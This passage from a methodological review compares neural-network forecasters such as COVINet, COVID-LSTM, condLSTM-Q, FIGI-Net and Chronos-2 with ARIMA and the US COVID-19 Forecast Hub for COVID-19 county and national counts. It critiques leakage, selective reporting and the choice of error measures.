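For deaths, COVINet has the lowest absolute error in the table but ranks tenth out of eleven on relative error over all states, behind the baseline. It evidently did well in large states and poorly in small ones. According to the abstract, however, it outperformed all its competitors on both measures.

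Two details of the test also favour the network. The Hub teams filed their forecasts before the outcomes were known, while Jiang and colleagues ran COVINet afterwards. They also chose the network's size and dropout rates by the lowest relative error, without describing a validation period separate from the test. The dates of the test are unclear: the abstract gives the four weeks before 26 April 2021, but the methods section gives 27 January to 23 March. Jiang and colleagues did average the results over 50 runs, so a lucky starting point cannot explain the lead.

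Kapoor, Ben and colleagues (2020) at Google Research used a graph neural network in *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks*. It linked each county to its own earlier days and, through mobility data, to the counties its residents travelled to. Its error on a log scale was 6 percent below that of the best baseline. The gain is modest, but because the comparison is with the best baseline, one badly fitted competitor can't inflate it. That possibility is the main doubt about the 83 percent lead in the UCLA table.

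Kapoor and colleagues also report that the correlation between forecasts and outcomes rose from 0.9978 to 0.998. This adds little evidence of better forecasts, because county counts range from almost nothing to many thousands, so nearly any sensible forecast has a correlation close to 1. Doubling every forecast would also leave the correlation unchanged.

### Forecasts for whole countries

Most early forecasters worked with national rather than county counts. Lucic and colleagues cite LSTM papers on Canada and China and ARIMA papers on Italy and Saudi Arabia. The errors reported in such papers cannot be used to rank the methods, because a country whose epidemic has levelled off is much easier to forecast than one where cases are doubling every week.

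Comparisons in which both methods forecast the same country still differ from a county study. National counts are large and fairly smooth, which suits ARIMA. A network trained on one country has a single series, with at most 100 daily counts between 22 January and the end of April 2020. It lacks the main advantage of a pooled county network, which can learn from places where the virus arrived earlier. Cerqueira and colleagues found that statistical methods generally ranked better on series of this length. It is therefore surprising when an LSTM clearly beats ARIMA on one country's early counts, and the first things to check are the order of the ARIMA model and whether the network trained on any of the test days.

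Testing many countries makes a result less dependent on one epidemic curve. *Evaluating data-driven methods for short-term forecasts of cumulative SARS-CoV2 cases* (Ahmad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to 187 countries at horizons of up to four weeks. That is enough to count how often each method is the most accurate and to check whether the best method changes with the size of the outbreak. A study of ten countries has much less statistical power. If two methods are equally good and the countries are independent, one or the other will be more accurate in at least eight of the ten about 11 percent of the time.

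### Who won, and against what

The county and cluster studies differ in nearly every choice that affects the result.

| Study | Target and horizon | ARIMA model | Main error measure | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and Gore | Cumulative cases, 1–7 days | Fixed order | Median absolute error | "Moving average" |
| Altieri and colleagues | Cumulative deaths, 3–14 days | None | Average percentage error | Linear and shared exponential combined |
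| Lucic and colleagues | New cases and deaths, 7 days | Seasonal, order chosen from residuals | Mean absolute error | ARIMA in 7 of 9 clusters |
| Doe and colleagues | Cumulative cases, 14 days | None | Mean squared error | Average of 20 networks |
| Fazeli and colleagues | New deaths, 10 days | Order chosen by ADF tests and AIC | RMSE | Network, but ARIMA without New York |
| Jiang and colleagues | Cumulative deaths, 7 days | None | Absolute and relative error | Network on absolute error, CDC ensemble on relative error |

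The method that researchers put more work into tended to win, while the length of the series had no clear relation to the result. ARIMA lost with a fixed order in Virginia but won when Lucic and colleagues added a weekly term and examined its residuals, and networks won in studies that focused on networks. The error measure also mattered. Networks did best on measures dominated by large places, and two of them lost their lead when New York was left out or when small states counted equally.

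Selective publication could produce much the same pattern, even if no individual study contains a mistake. Suppose a network and an ARIMA model are equally accurate, and the measured difference between them varies by chance from study to study with a standard deviation of 10 percent. If researchers publish only the comparisons in which the network does better, its average published lead will be 8 percent. If they publish only leads of more than 10 percent, the average will be about 15 percent.

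The same thing can happen within a study, because a researcher has more reason to keep adjusting a losing network than a losing ARIMA model. Researchers also choose which targets, horizons and measures to put in the abstract, as COVINet shows.

Some groups published unfavourable results. Doe and colleagues reported how badly their larger network performed, and Altieri and colleagues listed the predictors that failed, but both groups also had a better method to present. A group whose only network lost to ARIMA would have had less to publish, and nobody knows how many such groups there were.

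Readers can check a study for selective reporting when its forecasts are published. Lynch and Gore released all 1,329,404 of their forecasts, including those from the 17 ARIMA orders that the main article left out.

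## What studies with longer series found

In the experiment by Cerqueira and colleagues, machine-learning methods caught up with statistical ones when the series had about 144 observations. A daily series that began on 1 March 2020 reached that length on 22 July. Later county networks had at least that much data, and several beat a naive forecast by a wide margin, but their developers did not test them against a tuned ARIMA model. In a recent study that compared ARIMA with a small network on national counts, ARIMA mostly did better.

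### The Forecast Hub as a benchmark

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gave later researchers a harder baseline to beat than a forecast of no new cases. Every week, teams submitted forecasts for the country, states and counties before anyone knew the outcomes. The main targets were one to four weeks ahead. Each covered a single week from Sunday to Saturday, so a two-week-ahead forecast was the count for the second week alone.

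The Hub also issued two forecasts of its own, a baseline that repeats the latest week's count and an ensemble that takes the median of all eligible forecasts for each place and week. One extreme forecast has little effect on the median. If five teams forecast 80, 90, 100, 120 and 900 cases, the median is 100 and the mean is 258. The ensemble drew on fewer than ten models in April 2020 and on 49 in December, although not every team covered every place.

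Many teams could not beat the baseline. Hossain and Alam (2026) report in *Fractional-Order Hybrid SIR Forecasting of COVID-19 in Bangladesh and the United States* that only about two thirds of the evaluated Hub models beat it. Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021), in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, cite an assessment in which about half of the submitted models had larger errors than the baseline. Universities, companies and government groups put serious effort into these models, so a new network with a year of data may not do better than repeating last week's count.

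### COVID-LSTM against the Hub

Lucas and colleagues built COVID-LSTM to forecast weekly cases in the counties of the 48 contiguous states. It uses ten weeks of a county's data to predict the number of new cases in a later week. The network has two LSTM layers of 64 units each and an ordinary layer of 32 units. The researchers trained ten copies from different random starting weights and used the median forecast.

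Besides case counts and temperatures, the inputs include two kinds of Facebook data. One measures how much people in the county were moving around. The other, called social proximity to cases, averages the case rates in all other counties, weighted by how many Facebook friendships link them to this one. If a county has 70 percent of its outside ties with a place that reports 10 cases per 10,000 people and 30 percent with a place that reports 40, its value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19. The measure can rise before local cases do, and an ARIMA model of the county's own series can't use that information.

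The test ran for 17 weeks, from 31 October 2020 to 20 February 2021. For each forecast date, the training data ran from 1 April 2020 up to that date. The table gives the mean absolute error in weekly cases per county.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-LSTM | 87.3 | 111.0 | 121.5 | 133.2 |
| Hub ensemble | 78.8 | 121.9 | 155.4 | 183.3 |
| Hub baseline | 91.1 | 139.6 | 180.1 | 214.6 |
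| Facebook's recurrent network | 98.3 | 157.0 | 192.1 | 213.1 |
| Google and Harvard's SEIR model | 136.1 | 200.9 | 259.9 | 321.3 |

COVID-LSTM's one-week forecasts were only 4 percent better than a baseline that repeated the last count, and worse than the ensemble's. Its four-week error was 38 percent below the baseline's and 27 percent below the ensemble's. Facebook's network, which also was recurrent and used mobility data, did worse than the baseline at one, two and three weeks and barely better at four. A recurrent design and several months of data were evidently not enough by themselves to guarantee better forecasts than the baseline.

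The comparison does not include ARIMA. The most similar model in it is an autoregressive model from Carnegie Mellon University, which covered only 199 counties, so its average error in cases cannot be compared with those of the other models. Lucas and colleagues also report percentage errors for the 50 most populous counties. On that measure, the autoregressive model was about as accurate as the baseline at one and two weeks and slightly more accurate at three and four. COVID-LSTM's error was 9 percent lower than the autoregressive model's at one week and 19 to 28 percent lower after that. This is the study's best evidence that a network can beat a linear time-series model, although it covers only large counties, where counts are smoothest.

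Between the second and fourth weeks, the errors of the ensemble and the baseline grew by about half, while COVID-LSTM's grew by only 20 percent. It is unusual for a model to do worse than others at one week and so clearly better at four. A plausible explanation is that COVID-LSTM had less bias than the ensemble, whose four-week forecasts, added up over the country, were too low while cases rose and too high while they fell. But a fault in the training data could produce the same pattern. A four-week training example pairs ten weeks of input with a count four weeks later, so the input of the last usable example has to end four weeks before the forecast date. The article describes the training examples only for the one-week forecast, so whether the longer forecasts met this condition would have to be checked in the published code.

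Lucas and colleagues, like the COVINet team, made their forecasts after the outcomes were known, probably from revised counts, so the Hub's teams had a harder task. The 17 weekly tests also cover only one rise and fall, and four-week forecasts made on successive dates miss the same turning point.

Adding data on income, age, race, population density and voting to the inputs barely changed the one-week error, which was 88.1 with the added data and 87.3 without it. Altieri and colleagues had also found that demographic data did not improve their county death forecasts. The length of the input window mattered more. The researchers used cross-validation on the training data to choose a window of the previous nine weeks. With six weeks, the one-week error would have been about 94, worse than the baseline's.

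Scoring the forecasts against a seven-day rolling average instead of the raw counts cut the one-week error by 28 percent, to 62.6, but the four-week error by only 9 percent. Reporting noise therefore makes up a good part of the error at short horizons, and more training data will not remove it.

COVID-LSTM could not have been trained in the first weeks of the epidemic, because each training example needs at least eleven weeks of data, ten for the input and one for the target. The 66 days from 1 March to 5 May contain only nine full weeks. By the end of October, the 30 weeks of data since 1 April gave each county 20 examples, or about 62,000 in all.

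Lucas and colleagues dropped any example whose input included a week with no new cases, because such weeks often reflected irregular reporting. One such week in the middle of a county's series would remove ten of its 20 examples. In the spring of 2020, this rule would have excluded most rural American counties. They also expect an LSTM to have more trouble learning from data with more zeros.

### A death forecaster that kept running for a year

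*condLSTM-Q* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) forecasts each county's daily deaths for the next 14 days from the previous seven days of data. The researchers developed the network during a campaign at the California Institute of Technology in spring 2020, stopped changing its design in mid-June, and kept retraining it on new data until June 2021. This is a more demanding test than most because they could not adjust the design to fit later waves.

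condLSTM-Q takes eight daily series, including cases, deaths and mobility, and 50 fixed features of the county. It uses the fixed features to set the network's starting memory, which in an ordinary LSTM is zero or random. Jo and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which repeats the fixed features on every day of the input.

They trained both versions to predict nine quantiles, from the value that deaths should stay below 10 percent of the time to the one they should stay below 90 percent of the time. The loss for quantile q is

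loss = max[q·(y − f), (q − 1)·(y − f)]

where y is the outcome and f the forecast. At q = 0.9, a forecast that is four deaths too low costs 3.6 and one that is four too high costs 0.4, which pushes the forecast up until the outcome exceeds it only one time in ten. The new design lowered the average loss by 17 percent in the two weeks from 22 May and by 25 percent in the following two weeks. In New York County, where the difference was largest, condLSTM-Q had picked up the decline in deaths while the other version still predicted a rise.

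The researchers compared two versions of an LSTM but did not test either against ARIMA, so we can't tell from their results whether either is better than ARIMA. The only outside forecast they used for comparison was the state forecast from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. They added up their county forecasts for each state and compared the root mean square errors with IHME's over two-week periods. condLSTM-Q did worse than IHME in early May 2020 and slightly better in most periods afterwards.

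Jo and colleagues also scored a forecast of zero deaths in every state, which few studies do. Its errors rose and fell in much the same pattern as those of condLSTM-Q and the IHME model, which they take as a sign that both models missed something. The similarity also means that a falling error over the summer, as in the UCLA study's July test, is poor evidence that a model has learned.

Each county's single-number forecast was the average of its nine quantiles. This can underestimate deaths in small counties. If a county has a 5 percent chance of one death on a given day, all nine quantiles are zero and so is their average, but the expected number of deaths is 0.05. Across a thousand such counties, the summed forecast would miss 50 deaths a day on average. A pooled forecaster judged on state totals should predict the mean directly.

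Training on a longer series did not keep the network accurate. At the beginning of 2021 it predicted far more deaths than the country reported, and its forecasts stabilized only after the middle of February. Jo and colleagues suggest that vaccines and better hospital treatment had changed the relation between the inputs and deaths. Vaccines can explain little of that change, since fewer than 4 percent of Americans had received a dose by 22 January. The network had by then trained on ten months of data, much of it from a time when the same number of cases led to more deaths. Jo and colleagues propose discarding the oldest data as one remedy.

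The importance of the inputs also changed. The researchers shuffled one input at a time and measured how much worse the forecasts became. Fixed features such as local economic output mattered most in May 2020, when the daily series were short. Among the daily inputs, recent deaths and cases mattered most in May, July and October. Economic output largely reflects population, so the early network may have learned little more than which counties had many people.

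(The article gives 316,224 training examples for early August 2020. With 3,114 counties and 116 possible windows in 136 days, the number should be 361,224, so two digits have probably changed places.)

Another county-level neural network used gated recurrent units to predict cases, deaths and the reproduction number up to 30 days ahead. *A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases* reports accurate predictions for most counties, but a forecast of zero daily deaths would also be accurate for most of them.

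### FIGI-Net and the 75-day window

Song, Clemente and colleagues (2025) had two years of counts for *Fine-grained forecasting of COVID-19 trends at the county level*, but their network, FIGI-Net, trains only on the latest 75 days, nine more than a forecaster had on 5 May 2020. They chose this length using data up to 17 October 2020 and tested the network on the following 18 months. Longer windows still improved forecasts one week ahead but made little difference at two weeks, and a short window lets the network adapt when a new variant or policy changes the epidemic.

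Each training example has 45 days of input and 15 days of target, so 75 days give 16 overlapping examples per county and about 50,000 in total. The network is a stacked bidirectional LSTM, which reads the input window both forwards and backwards. A forecast can use both directions because the whole window lies in the past. Song and colleagues first trained one network on all counties. They then sorted the counties into eight groups with similar recent patterns of cases and deaths and trained a separate copy of the network further on each group.

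FIGI-Net's root mean square error was 90 percent lower than the naive forecast's at one day, 83 percent lower at seven days and 45 percent lower at fourteen. A bidirectional LSTM without the grouping had reductions of 85, 75 and 44 percent, so the grouping made almost no difference at fourteen days.

The one-day figure is hard to believe. The counts are averages over the current day and the six before it, so six of the seven days in tomorrow's average are already known. If n(t) is the raw count on day t, the naive forecast of tomorrow's average is wrong by

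[n(t+1) − n(t−6)] / 7

which is one seventh of the difference between tomorrow's count and the count on the same weekday last week. To cut this error by 90 percent, a network would have to predict tomorrow's raw count with a tenth of the error of repeating last week's. County reporting is nowhere near that regular. Perhaps the naive forecast used raw counts while the network used averages, in which case much of the gain came from the smoothing. Another possibility is that some information about the following days reached the network.

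The linear baseline, an autoregressive model, was also weak, doing worse than the naive forecast at seven days. A linear autoregression is identical to the naive forecast when yesterday's count has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0, so a well-fitted one should rarely do much worse. Like ARIMA in the UCLA study, this model may have failed because of how the researchers fitted it.

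FIGI-Net also had less than half the county error of the Hub's ensemble over one- and two-week horizons. Part of this lead could come from comparing forecasts for different periods. Song and colleagues treated the ensemble's two-week forecast as a 14-day total and added up their own daily forecasts to match, but the Hub's figure covers only the second week. In a county with a steady 100 cases a week, a perfect Hub forecast of 100 would look 100 cases too low against a two-week total of 200. Unless they first added the ensemble's forecast for week one, the two-week comparison is not valid, though the one-week comparison is unaffected.

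The two studies that compared an LSTM with the ensemble one week ahead disagree. COVID-LSTM was about 11 percent worse than the ensemble on mean absolute error, while FIGI-Net was much better than the ensemble on squared error. The studies cover different periods, and squared error gives the largest counties more weight, but these differences seem too small to explain the disagreement. Running both networks from their public code on the same dates would be the obvious next step.

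### ARIMA and a small network on national counts

Hossain and Alam made a comparison that the county studies lack, but only for national case counts in the United States and Bangladesh. They made forecasts on 27 weekly dates from 15 April to 14 October 2021. On each date they used AIC to choose a new ARIMA order, with d = 1, up to three autoregressive and two moving-average terms, and an optional constant. They fitted the model to the logarithm of the seven-day average.

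The network predicts the same logarithm from its last seven values. It is a feed-forward network, not a recurrent one, with layers of eight and four units, and its prediction is the median of the forecasts from ten copies. Both methods trained on data from 1 March 2021 onward, so they had about six weeks of history at the first date and 32 weeks at the last. The network has 105 weights and had fewer than 40 training examples at the first date, so the study is more relevant to short series than its date suggests.

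| Country and counts scored | Days ahead | ARIMA, mean absolute error | Network, mean absolute error | ARIMA, percentage error | Network, percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, seven-day average | 7 | 4,562 | 7,940 | 9.1 | 22.1 |
| US, seven-day average | 14 | 8,650 | 12,352 | 15.9 | 26.7 |
| US, raw daily counts | 7 | 27,000 | 31,031 | 69.7 | 103.5 |
| US, raw daily counts | 14 | 28,831 | 33,306 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
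| Bangladesh, seven-day average | 7 | 515 | 559 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| Bangladesh, seven-day average | 14 | 1,223 | 1,186 | 19.5 | 31.6 |
| Bangladesh, raw daily counts | 7 | 1,228 | 1,189 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Bangladesh, raw daily counts | 14 | 1,843 | 1,660 | 39.9 | 48.0 |

ARIMA had the lower percentage error in all eight rows and the lower absolute error in five. The recurrent network had the lower absolute error in the other three, all for Bangladesh. Since its percentage error was higher in those same rows, it must have done relatively badly when counts were low.

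On the smoothed US counts, ARIMA's seven-day error was 43 percent lower than the network's. On the raw counts the difference shrinks to 13 percent, because both methods predict a smooth level and miss the weekly reporting cycle. US reports averaged about 55,000 cases on Sundays and 112,000 on Mondays. Repeating the count from the same weekday of the previous week gave a seven-day percentage error of 28, compared with 70 for ARIMA and 104 for the network. A forecaster predicting raw daily counts should restore the weekday pattern to the forecast before choosing a model.

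The study mainly examines a hybrid method that calculates a daily transmission rate from reported cases, forecasts that rate, and puts the forecast into the SIR equations (the SEIR model without its exposed group). Hossain and Alam forecast the rate with both a linear autoregression and a network of the same design as before, which is a cleaner test of nonlinearity. In the standard version of the method, the linear forecaster had the lower seven-day percentage error on smoothed counts in both countries, at 10.1% against 13.4% in Bangladesh and 9.2% against 9.8% in the United States. On raw counts, the network had a slightly lower seven-day error in both countries.

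Even with 27 dates, two unusual weeks could decide a ranking. In Bangladesh the linear hybrid had a lower mean absolute error than ARIMA only because of 22 and 29 July, when testing and reported cases fell sharply around Eid al-Adha and then rebounded. ARIMA extended both the fall and the rebound too far. On the other 25 dates, ARIMA had the lower average error. None of the differences between the hybrid and ARIMA was statistically significant in either country.

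Like the networks in the early national studies, this one was trained on only one series, so the result doesn't show how a recurrent network trained on many series together would compare with an ARIMA model built with equal care.

### Models trained on other series

Researchers have since taken pooling much further with pretrained forecasting models, often called foundation models, which learn their weights once from a huge collection of real or artificial series. Such a model can forecast a new series from its recent values without further training, so a few weeks of a county's data can be enough.

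Most of these models are transformers, networks that weigh each part of the input by its relevance to the next value, using a mechanism called attention. TimesFM cuts the series into short patches and predicts what follows them. The original Chronos rescales each series and sorts its values into a fixed set of bins, so predicting the next count resembles predicting the next word in a text. Rescaling lets a model reuse patterns across places of different size. Counts of 2, 4 and 6 divided by their average become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and so do counts of 200, 400 and 600. But rescaling fails in a county with no deaths, as it does for an LSTM, and it hides the fact that a rise from 2 to 6 is much more likely to be chance than a rise from 200 to 600.

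*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, against 13 other methods on 40 sets of epidemic data. The sets cover eight diseases, with 21 on COVID-19, and range from 60 to 2,088 observations. The table shows the average rank by root mean square error for the shortest forecasts (seven days for daily data), where 1 is best and 15 is worst. It also shows the seven-day errors for three COVID-19 data sets.

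| Method | Average rank, all 40 sets | Spain, 65 days | Chile, 97 days | United States, 1,157 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 3.5 | 449 |
| TimesFM | 3.4 | 15.2 | 6.3 | 420 |
| KAN, a network with adjustable curves in place of weights | 5.2 | 29.8 | 6.4 | 538 |
| DLinear, a linear model | 7.4 | 18.0 | 13.6 | 1,568 |
| Random forest | 8.1 | 30.6 | 8.4 | 364 |
| LSTM | 10.2 | 20.5 | 2.1 | 848 |
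| Naive | 12.0 | 180.1 | 2.4 | 1,502 |

The Spanish data are the closest in length to the early county series. They cover 19 regions from 21 March to 24 May 2020, and only 7 percent of the values are zero. Holding back the last week for testing leaves 58 days. The trained methods used 24 days of input and 12 of output, which gives 23 overlapping training windows. Chronos-2, which needed no training on these data, had the lowest error of the 15 methods, 38 percent below the LSTM's.

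Chile's data also resemble the US county data in having many zeros, which make up 71 percent of the values. On these data the pretrained models were less accurate than the LSTM and even the naive forecast. Panja and colleagues report more generally that the pretrained models' lead was less consistent on short series with many zeros. At a horizon of 30 days, however, Chronos-2 had the lowest errors in cases for Chile as well. One data set with 15 series can't settle how such models would perform on 3,143 counties, but it covers the conditions that matter most for those counties.

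In the US row, the ranking again depends on the error measure. A random forest had the lowest root mean square error of these methods, but its mean absolute error was 275 cases, compared with 199 for Chronos-2. The forest presumably made fewer large errors.

The LSTM ranked low partly because Panja and colleagues left the methods at their default settings and trained them for a fixed number of rounds with a single random seed. The county teams, in contrast, tuned their networks and averaged over several runs. The benchmark also includes no ARIMA or exponential smoothing model, so it cannot show whether pretraining beats a good statistical baseline.

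Its naive forecast is also suspect. The article describes it as a random walk, which repeats the last observed value. In the Czech data, which end in May 2024, this forecast missed by about 217 cases per region on average, while Chronos-2 missed by less than one. The naive forecast's mean absolute error and root mean square error were practically identical, so it was off by nearly the same amount every day. The last observed value could be that far off only if cases had suddenly collapsed in every region on the first test day. Forecasting the average of the whole series, including the big waves of earlier years, would produce this kind of error. If the software did that, the naive forecast's last place in most of the rankings doesn't show how hard it is to beat the latest count.

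Several of the long COVID-19 series end in 2023 or 2024, when some countries were reporting hardly any cases. The test period comes at the end of each series, so many of the best scores on long series come from weeks with few reported cases. A forecaster would learn more from test dates spread over the rises and peaks.

Pretraining also creates a new risk of leakage. Public training data from many countries may include the epidemic that a model is later used to forecast, or a neighbouring area's wave from the same month, as in the stock-market example by Meyer and colleagues. Artificial training data reduce this risk, and Chronos-2 was trained largely on such data. TimesFM was also trained on many real series, so a careful study would test it only on outbreaks that began after its training data end. A forecaster in a future epidemic would not have this problem, because the training data could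 not include the new outbreak.

In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) studied what a model should be pretrained on. They forecast influenza in the ten health regions of the United States one to four weeks ahead, using about twenty years of weekly data on doctors' visits and about three seasons of hospital admissions. Each forecast used the data as they stood on the forecast date. They tested models on later weeks in the same regions and, separately, on regions not used in training.

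Researchers in one study tried pretraining on COVID-19 deaths, influenza admissions, California road traffic and the 100,000 mixed series of the M4 forecasting competition. Pretraining helped most for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, and most of all when the pretraining data came from a process closely related to influenza. Models built on large language models did worse than those designed for numbers. The best results came from a combination of several pretrained forecasters, which the same group had developed earlier. All 17 models in the comparison were neural networks, so the size of the gain over ARIMA is unknown.

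Their finding suggests that in the first weeks of a new respiratory disease, a network could be trained on how outbreaks grow, peak and decline using influenza admissions, which already exist for many seasons and places. The network would still need to be tested against a pooled ARIMA model on short county series full of zeros, since these are much harder to forecast than twenty years of regional influenza data.
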